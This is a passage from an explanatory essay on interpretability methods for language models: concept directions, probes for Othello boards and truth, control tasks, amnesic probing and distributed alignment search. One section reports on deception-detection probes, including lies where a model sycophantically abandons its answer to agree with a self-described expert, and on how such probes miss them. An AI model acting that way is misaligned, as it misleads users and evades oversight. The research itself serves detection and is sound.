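the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Measuring with this M amounts to whitening, which means stretching and squeezing the space until the word vectors vary equally in all directions. The assumption doesn't quite determine M, however. It leaves one free number per dimension, or 4,096 of them in the model they tested. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they set them all to 1.

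This inner product solves the problem with A. When A changes the word vectors, their covariance changes to compensate exactly, so the measured angle stays the same. Other inner products also have this property. For example, weighting words by how often they occur in text, instead of counting each vocabulary entry once, would give a different covariance matrix. The resulting angles would also be unaffected by A, but they would differ from the first set.

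### What the tests on LLaMA-2 showed

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, including verb forms, plurals, country and capital, and translation between languages. Each concept had 4 to 63 word pairs. The researchers compared each pair with a direction averaged from the concept's other pairs, so that the pair's own contribution couldn't raise its alignment. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with the direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

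The word directions also worked as probes. The French-to-Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, and the gender direction, as expected, did not.

To steer the model, they converted the gender direction into a context direction and added it to the final state. Without steering, the most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". At a strength of 0.1 it was "Queen", and at 0.4 "king" had dropped out of the top five. On another prompt, "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely next word at 0.4 was "woman", followed by "queen". In a broader test, the same vector changed the odds of "queen" against "king" but hardly affected the odds of "King" against "king".

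The steering experiment edits the state immediately before the final scores are computed, so adding αc changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by exactly αc · (u_queen − u_king). The result shows only that the estimated vector has the right dot products with these word differences. It gives no evidence that earlier layers compute gender along this direction, and Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work.

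Most pairs of unrelated concepts were close to perpendicular under the causal inner product. Surprisingly, most were also close to perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, although the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many others. In Google's Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product failed, but the causal inner product still seemed to work.

### Perpendicular directions without any learning

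A follow-up by the same group, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), extended the approach to more than 900 concepts arranged in hierarchies, such as mammals within animals. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reran the follow-up's experiments on cases where the predicted geometry should be absent. A made-up category containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine" gave the same perpendicular pattern as real categories. So did joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, and a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

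If a vocabulary has no more words than the space has dimensions, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, and any grouping of words, even an arbitrary one, then satisfies the predicted relations. Real vocabularies are too large for this, but random vectors in d dimensions typically have cosines of about 1/√d in magnitude, or 0.016 for d = 4,096, so we should expect directions to be nearly perpendicular by default.

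Some of the similarity between related concepts could also come from subtracting the same word. Suppose the vectors for "accept", "accepts" and "accepted" are perpendicular to each other and have the same length. Then "accepts" minus "accept" and "accepted" minus "accept" have a cosine of 0.5 because both subtract "accept". Park and colleagues found a group of verb concepts with related directions, and the word pairs for these concepts share many verbs.

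This null model doesn't explain the leave-one-out result, because with random word vectors, "queen" minus "king" would have no tendency to align with "woman" minus "man". The evidence that word pairs share directions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the angles between those directions are meaningful.

The causal inner product is still used, for example in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026). In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether it helps to carry a concept direction from one language to another. They whitened each language's space, found the rotation that best aligned the two, and compared the transported direction with the one they computed in the target language. As a control, they repeated the test with a fake covariance matrix that had the real variances but random directions. Across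 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real matrix beat alignment without whitening 50.3% of the time, and whitening with the fake matrix did so 51.0% of the time.

This is a negative result for this application, but a weak test of the theory. Neither version did better than chance, so there was hardly any benefit to compare against the control. The score was also an ordinary cosine, so the test used one measure of angle to evaluate another.

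A second finding, from Acharya and colleagues, fits the theory better. Concept directions from activations lie mostly where the word vectors vary little, while differences between word vectors lie where those vectors vary a lot. Multiplying by the inverse covariance should produce this kind of contrast. For example, if the word vectors have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, the word direction (2, 1) becomes the context direction (0.5, 1).

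### Why word pairs should be parallel at all

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) treats each next word as the result of a list of yes-or-no concepts. The context determines the answers to some of these and leaves the others open.

Consider first the contexts that leave gender open, and suppose that in all of them the odds of "queen" against "king" equal the odds of "woman" against "man". (The prompt may make "king" far likelier than "man". Only the ratio within each pair matters.) By the log-odds formula,

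[(u_queen − u_king) − (u_woman − u_man)] · h = 0

for every such context. If these states span the whole space, the bracket must be zero, and the two differences are identical. If they span less, the differences agree within the part they do span.

Equal odds in every context is a strong assumption about real text, so the second argument relies on the training procedure. When a context determines the gender, the wrong word should have a probability near zero. No finite score makes it exactly zero, so training keeps increasing the dot product. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified loss built only from such contexts, gradient descent turns all the pairs' differences towards one direction. With a suitable starting point, it also aligns the word direction with the context direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines were all 0.97 or higher. In LLaMA-2,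 matching word and context directions were more similar than mismatched ones, but much less so than in the simulations.

This may justify using ordinary angles, which the loss alone does not. All versions of the model related by some A have the same loss, but gradient descent reaches some more easily than others. It may tend towards versions in which unrelated concepts are close to perpendicular. That would account for the LLaMA-2 result, but the Gemma-2B result is a reason not to rely on it.

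### What equal predictions guarantee

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that if two models make identical predictions, their final states differ only by an invertible linear map, which A already covers. This holds when both models have the same number of dimensions and the states and word differences of at least one of them span its whole space. In experiments, representations from separate training runs came closer to differing only by a linear map as models and datasets grew.

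Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, dropped both conditions. Without them, the two models' representations need to match only in the part of the space that affects predictions, and can differ in any way elsewhere. Within the part that affects predictions, two word differences are parallel exactly when one pair's log odds are the same multiple of the other's in every context. Whether word pairs are parallel therefore depends only on a model's predictions, so models with the same predictions have the same parallel pairs. Parallel pairs need not be related in meaning, since two pairs of gibberish strings could also be parallel.

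Real models never make exactly the same predictions, so these theorems apply to them only approximately. Marconato and colleagues also point out that researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the full space, where the theorem doesn't guarantee them. Something else about training or architecture must favour these parallel differences, and the gradient-descent argument is one possible explanation.

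### Which uses of cosine similarity hold up

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, propose that anyone making a claim about representations should state which changes of coordinates it has to survive. Their audit of common measurements includes these cases:

| Claim | Any invertible linear map | Rotation and uniform rescaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
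| Two directions are parallel | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Two directions are perpendicular | Can fail | Survives | Survives |
| Activations vary most along this direction | Can fail | Survives | Survives |
| This steering vector has length 5 | Can fail | Can fail | Survives |

The first column applies only to the final state, after the last normalisation. Earlier in the residual stream, normalisation divides each state by roughly its length. The matrix A from the example lengthens (0, 1) to 1.41 but leaves (1, 0) unchanged, so normalisation would divide the two by different amounts and later layers could no longer undo the change. Rotations are still possible because they preserve lengths, but they also preserve angles, so cosines in the residual stream are less arbitrary than the argument about the final layer suggests.

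Inside an MLP, we can't mix neurons because of the nonlinearity, but we can still rescale them. With ReLU, we can multiply a neuron's read vector and constant by 10 and divide its write vector by 10 without changing the output. If we do this to the first of two neurons, the activations (1, 1) and (1, 0) become (10, 1) and (10, 0), and their cosine similarity rises from 0.71 to 0.995.

Attention layers allow more freedom because they compare vectors called queries and keys by dot product, so a linear map applied to the keys can be undone in the queries. A common way of encoding word positions reduces this freedom without removing it. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff can discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. It may still work well in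 practice, but the cosines can't explain the function that the model computes.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one trained set of weights are real, but argue that these angles are facts only about those weights. A researcher who wants to make a more general claim, they say, has to show that the angles recur when the model is trained again. This requirement seems fair, and few studies meet it.

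A probe and a steering vector change differently under A. A steering vector v becomes Av, like the activations, while a probe w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw, so that its readings stay the same. If both start as (1, 0), the matrix in the example leaves the steering vector at (1, 0) and turns the probe into (1, −1). Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.71, but their dot product is still 1. The dot product is the more useful number because it gives the amount by which steering changes the probe's reading. Similarly, the dot product of a steering vector with the word direction for language shows whether steering towards female words at the final layer will disturb the language, which the cosine between two steering vectors doesn't show. In earlier layers, the researcher usually has to run the model and measure the effect.

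Cosine similarity is still a reasonable way to check whether two methods have found similar directions at the same point in the same model's residual stream, but it needs a baseline. Random vectors are too lenient a baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations above the mean for random vectors, but even unrelated activations can have high cosines because activations cluster in a narrow cone. Differences between random pairs of words or prompts are a better baseline. A cosine near zero is poor evidence that two concepts are independent, since nonsense categories produce it too.

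The cosine between directions from two different models is meaningful only after fitting a map from one model's activation space to the other's. If the first space has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a linear map can usually match the two sets of activations perfectly, whatever the models have learned. The map therefore has to be tested on inputs that were not used to fit it.

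## Probes for board positions and for truth

Comparing pairs of words can't isolate properties such as whether a statement is true or whether a square on a game board holds a black disc. To find directions for these properties, researchers usually train a probe, and they must choose in advance what it should predict. For board positions, a reasonable choice of labels turned out not to match the variable the network used. One research group tried to find a direction for truth without using labels.

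### Reading an Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the mover's own. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, such as E3, not boards or rules. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without games that open with C5 still had an error rate of 0.02%.

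To find out whether the network tracks the board, Li and his colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they got wrong on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, against about 25% on the random network. The team concluded that the network represents the board, but that the representation is "nonlinear in an essential way".

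They then tested whether the network uses this information. They adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors (illegal moves included plus legal moves missed) from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

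### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to linear probes and changed the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both if one describes each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move. So they labelled squares "mine", "yours" or "empty". At the best layer for each probe, they report these error rates:

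| Probe | Labels | Squares wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m and t are equal, so its colour is the product mt. Suppose the activations contain m and t along separate directions. A linear probe computes am + bt + c, which gives

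- for black discs, a + b + c or −a − b + c
- for white discs, a − b + c or −a + b + c

The probe's outputs for the two black cases average c, and so do its outputs for the two white cases. A probe that put both black cases above some threshold and both white cases below it would need a higher average for black, so no choice of a, b and c works. A hidden layer can compute the product, so the nonlinear probe was doing part of the computation that finds the colour.

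The first linear probes could work only if the network tracked colour and represented it linearly. When the probes failed, Li and his co-authors concluded that the representation was not linear, but the mistake was assuming that the network tracked colour.

Their interventions couldn't have revealed this, because on black's turn changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "yours" to "mine", and the legal moves change in the same way under either description. To change a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a single vector for its square to the residual stream at every layer, and they used the same vector whoever was about to move. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. If the same vector turns a disc black on black's turn and white on white's turn, the later layers must be responding to whether the disc belongs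 to the player about to move.

This is unusually good evidence that a direction is a feature, though it doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the network's representation of the board still works then, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and his co-authors suspect that the network also has simpler circuits for late positions, when most of the empty squares are legal moves anyway.

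A classifier can match the linear black-and-white probe's 75% accuracy without information about flips, so that score doesn't by itself show partial success. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on a summary of the moves that included who had placed each disc but ignored all flips. They got 80% of squares right, compared with 74% for the linear black-and-white probe in Garg's tests. With ownership labels, classifiers using the same kind of summary got 81% and the linear probe got 99%, so only the ownership probe's score requires information about flips.

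Other studies support the ownership result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical accuracies for Othello-GPT, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, conclude that seven language models learned the board layout when trained on Othello.

Choosing the right variable is harder when nobody knows the rules the network follows. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of a distance. This could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description may be more natural because the law of gravity contains the square.

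### A search for truth without labels

A short program can label every square of an Othello board, but truth is harder to label because in the most interesting cases the model has information that its human labellers lack. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It looks for a direction whose readings satisfy the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

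The method starts with a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The researchers record the model's activations for both versions. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. Then they train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, by minimising

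[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answered 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term rewards confidence. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt given to a model called UnifiedQA, the model's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

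None of this requires the direction to represent truth in general. To argue that it does, Burns and his co-authors relied on the premise that few other features in a language model are consistent in this way.

### Why any property satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and write h = 1 if it does and h = 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two terms of the loss are

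[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second term is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. A sum of squares can't be negative, so no probe can do better than this one. Its answer is "Yes" exactly when the number of letters is even.

Their second theorem starts from any existing probe and replaces both probabilities with one minus their value wherever the probe's answer differs from the arbitrary property. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The pairs add up to 1.1 and 0.9, so both miss 1 by the same amount. The total loss is unchanged if the loss is corrected to treat confident "true" and confident "false" answers symmetrically.

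The theorems allow the probe to be any function, whereas the CCS probe is linear. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show that a real probe can express an arbitrary property or that training would find it. Also, both versions of a question have the same number of letters, so a direction for "even" gives the same reading on both, while the loss requires opposite readings. CCS needs a direction for a combined property, which holds when "even" goes with "Yes" or "odd" goes with "No". This property is a product of two variables, like the colour of an Othello disc. Truth naturally has this form, because "Yes" is the true answer to some questions and "No" to others, but one might expect few arbitrary properties to have it.

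### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The experiments suggest that such combinations are more common than that. Farquhar and his co-authors had CCS sort film reviews into positive and negative, using DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, now separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

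In a more realistic version, the prompt contained either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again chosen at random. CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. The team admits in a footnote that the probe could simply detect whether the word in Alice's sentence matches the answer at the end, rather than represent anyone's opinion.

A third experiment is harder to explain in that way. The prompt contained a few worked examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic, always giving the wrong answer for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. It didn't include her opinion on the final text. Nearly half of the CCS probes still gave the answer Alice would have given for texts about companies, while doing well on the other topics. Two simpler methods that don't use labels, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, mostly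 classified the texts about companies correctly.

PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most and ignores the rule about negation. Yet on ordinary prompts its answers agreed with those of CCS much more often than expected by chance. The logical rule therefore seems to contribute little. The results depend mostly on how the pairs are constructed, because once the researchers subtract the effect of "Yes" and "No", truth is often the largest difference left. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to repair CCS, identifies this as an implicit assumption of the method.

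Adding more rules of logic might exclude probes that detect the word "banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would be enough to isolate truth. The beliefs of a political group or a fictional character can be as consistent as the truth, and representing them would probably help a model predict what people write.

### Random labels as a control

Training with labels specifies the property, but the probe may learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with nonsense labels. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at the second task only by memorising each word's tag.

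A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A nonlinear probe, with a hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe's high score on the real tags is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar, because the probe does almost as well on random tags. When Hewitt and Liang reduced its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on the random tags dropped to 80.6% and accuracy on the real ones hardly changed.

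Two papers raise objections to this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same tag in the control task, so the task may be too easy and too unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the network has random weights. The score therefore reflects both how easily a probe can identify words in a given layer and how much the probe can memorise.

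A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains probes to separate successful from failed hidden states. Such a probe could score well by working out a state's position and guessing that position's usual success rate. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. The real probes were better by 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, measured in AUROC. (AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

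Random labels can't expose a shortcut that correlates with the real label. Garg looked for such shortcuts in well-known datasets by training classifiers on the text alone, with no access to a language model. The classifiers were 97 to 99% accurate at telling true from false statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. They also predicted users' age, gender, education and economic status from conversations with 92 to 98% accuracy, compared with 94 to 98% for published probes. A language model had written these conversations to reveal the attributes, so, as Garg says, the result neither establishes nor rules out an internal representation of the user.

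Even a probe that passes both tests shows only that the information is there to be read.

### Removing a property

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what happens. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Elazar and colleagues, does this for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. The procedure trains a linear probe, takes its direction u, and replaces every activation x with

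x − (u · x)u

so that nothing remains along u. It then trains a new probe on what is left and repeats the step until no linear probe works. If the model's word predictions get worse, that suggests it was using the property.

A probe can easily read a property that matters little to a model's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Elazar's team that probe accuracy doesn't necessarily track a property's importance for behaviour. It also cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task didn't require. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

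Performance can also drop because removing one feature's direction damages other features that overlap with it. Take the two overlapping features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example. Removing everything along the first turns the second into (0, 0.8), and a later layer that reads along (0.6, 0.8) now gets 0.64 instead of 1. Amnesic probing repeats this step many times. For comparison, Elazar and his co-authors removed directions found by probes trained on Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Performance again dropped significantly, although less steeply.

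*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested two later methods. Mean projection removes the differences between the groups' average activations, and LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents linear prediction. Both removed the target property more effectively than the original procedure, distorted the rest of the activation less, and passed the control tests that the original had failed.

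If performance doesn't drop, the result is also ambiguous. Suppose a researcher tried to remove disc colour from Othello-GPT. In the simple model above, no linear probe can read colour, so the researcher would find nothing to remove and the variables m and t would remain. The network would predict moves as well as before, and the researcher might conclude that it ignores which discs are black. Later parts of a network can also compensate for missing information, as Hu and colleagues note for attention heads. Exchanging a direction's value between two inputs is a more specific test than deleting it, but it has its own difficulties.

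### Transfer to new questions and new lies

Testing a probe on a different kind of data helps show what it detects, because accidental cues seldom carry over. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish-English translations. Garg's classifiers, trained on the wording of the same comparisons, were 49% accurate. A failure to transfer can also expose a cue. A probe that Marks and Tegmark trained only on "larger than" statements in a 13-billion-parameter model got 7% of "smaller than" statements right, as expected if it had learned to check whether the first number was bigger.

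Two studies from 2025 came to different conclusions about how far truth probes transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found "a high degree of generalization" across logical transformations and question-answering tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found that probes trained on each of seven datasets mostly failed on the others, and that training on a mixture of the datasets didn't fix this.

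Whether a truth probe works on negated statements can depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On the negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A direction for whether two things belong together would have this effect, because "Paris" and "France" belong together in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France". Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

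*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the broadest tests so far, on Llama-3.3-70B. It used five kinds of statement, which were true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or ethically. A probe trained on any one kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the others. But the probes did little better than chance, at around 0.55, on two kinds of lie. In the first, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In the second, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement counts as the lie. The probes tracked neither literal truth nor dishonesty on this second test, since a probe for literal truth should score close to 0, because the labels are reversed, and a probe for dishonesty should score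 close to 1.

Probes built to detect deception have similar problems. Researchers usually instruct a model to be honest or deceptive, train a probe to tell the two apart, and hope that it also detects lies the model was not instructed to tell. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe false alarms on honest responses and find that the choice of instructions accounts for 70.6% of the variation in performance. They think such probes pick up the intent to deceive more than the content of the lie. Their best universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, whereas matching a probe to each type of deception could have improved it by 0.108. The larger figure comes from choosing the probes after seeing the results, and in practice one would need to know in advance what kind of lie to expect.

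Poor transfer doesn't rule out a general truth direction. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, and it did well on every one, including the two kinds of lie. They infer that general directions exist but that training on a single domain fails to find them. However, a joint probe could also succeed without any shared variable. If factual truth lies along (1, 0) and honesty towards a user along (0, 1), a probe along (1, 1) detects both. Ying and colleagues mention a version of this explanation.

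Their comparison of probes is a useful sequel to the problem of angles. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data explained 98%. For probes w and v and covariance matrix Σ, the weighted version is

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

which is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. It stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, and it is closely related to what the researchers wanted to predict.

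Ying's team also tried steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with these directions on a set of factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the log odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average (about a 5% rise in the odds), while the general direction lowered them by 0.07 (about a 7% fall). Both effects are small, and the team notes that factual questions favour directions that came from factual data. Still, the general direction did not make the model more truthful, even though it separated true from false in every domain. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always go together.

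## Swapping a learned direction between two inputs

A probe can find a direction that separates true statements from false ones even if that direction has little effect on what the model writes. Researchers can instead search for a direction whose value, when copied from one input to another, changes the model's output in a way they predicted. If the output changes as predicted, they usually conclude that they have found a variable the model uses.

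### How the search works

Suppose that a model completes prompt A, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris" and prompt B, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". Patching from A into B along a unit vector v changes B's activation, act_B, to

act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

where p_A and p_B are the projections of act_A and act_B on v. If the model now says that the Colosseum is in Paris, v seems to carry the city.

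Distributed alignment search (DAS), which dates from 2023, finds v by training. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the model might be following and picks one of the algorithm's variables. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm predicts the answer if that variable had its value from A and everything else came from B. Gradient descent then adjusts v, but not the model's weights, to make the patched outputs match these predictions. For a variable that needs k dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the whole space and swaps k of the rotated coordinates. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the model gives the predicted answer.

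DAS can find variables that can't be found by looking at individual neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that takes two pairs of objects and must output "true" if both pairs match or both differ. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't match the variable "the first pair is the same" to any set of neurons, but they could after rotating a hidden layer.

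*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) states the usual inference that high interchange accuracy "means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". This inference assumes that a patch can work only by changing the variable the model itself uses.

### A patch that opens an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this assumption can fail. Two coordinates are enough to see why. Suppose that the output is simply the second coordinate of the activation, and that

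act_A = (1, 0), act_B = (0, 0), v = (1, 1)/√2

The output is 0 for both inputs. The projections are p_A = 1/√2 and p_B = 0, so patching from A into B gives

(0, 0) + (1/√2)(1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5)

The output rises to 0.5, although the second coordinate was 0 on both inputs.

Makelov and his co-authors call a direction causally disconnected if setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged, as with the first coordinate here. They call a direction dormant if swapping its value between real inputs changes almost nothing but some other value would change the output, as with the second coordinate. Patching either coordinate alone has no effect, because the output ignores the first and the second has the same value on both inputs. Patching along the diagonal v changes the output because it adds half of the difference between the inputs' first coordinates to the second coordinate.

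MLP layers offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. This means at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations vary with the input but can't affect anything later in the model.

### Name order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in a task that other researchers had analysed in detail. GPT-2 Small has to continue sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John bought a drink for", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. According to that analysis, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this information to find the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

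The team trained one DAS direction for name order in this MLP's neuron activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, and measured the percentage fall in the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. A fall of 100% makes the two names equally likely. Without patching, the logit difference averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name.

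| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP results follow the same pattern as the two-coordinate example. Patching along the learned direction removed almost half of the logit difference, whereas patching all 3,072 neurons made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output.

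The residual-stream direction is the paper's successful example. Removing its disconnected part, which the team defined as the part that three of the later heads cannot read, made little difference. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction those heads' attention was most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads that earlier work had identified as the source of the name-order signal write to it. So there is evidence, independent of the DAS score, that earlier parts of the model compute name order and later parts use it.

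Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects and wording. In the most informative check, a null model, the team replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, trained DAS on the resulting activations and added the effect of the patch to the real MLP's output. The direction they found had an even stronger effect than the one found with the trained weights. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence of what the MLP learned.

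Makelov and his co-authors expect to find such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal passing between them, so its disconnected dimensions will tend to vary with that signal. Its output weights can also write in any direction of the stream, including the one that later components read. They found similar directions for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, where patching was closely related to editing the model's weights.

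### Whether this is an illusion

Makelov and his co-authors called the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agreed that such directions are common but called them "simply facts about how networks work".

Wu and colleagues also disputed that DAS had found much in the MLP. In the original experiment, patching the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They got 4% and 70% when they repeated it, and they regarded 4% as a failure to find anything. They pointed out that a percentage fall in the logit difference can look large when nothing important has changed. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers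 that to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%.

That is a fair criticism of the measure, but GPT-2 wasn't close to undecided. A fall of 46.7% from 3.5 cuts the odds from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, a substantial effect for one direction in one layer. Makelov and his co-authors had also explained that they didn't rely on accuracy because models often spread a signal over several components, so changing one may not flip the answer.

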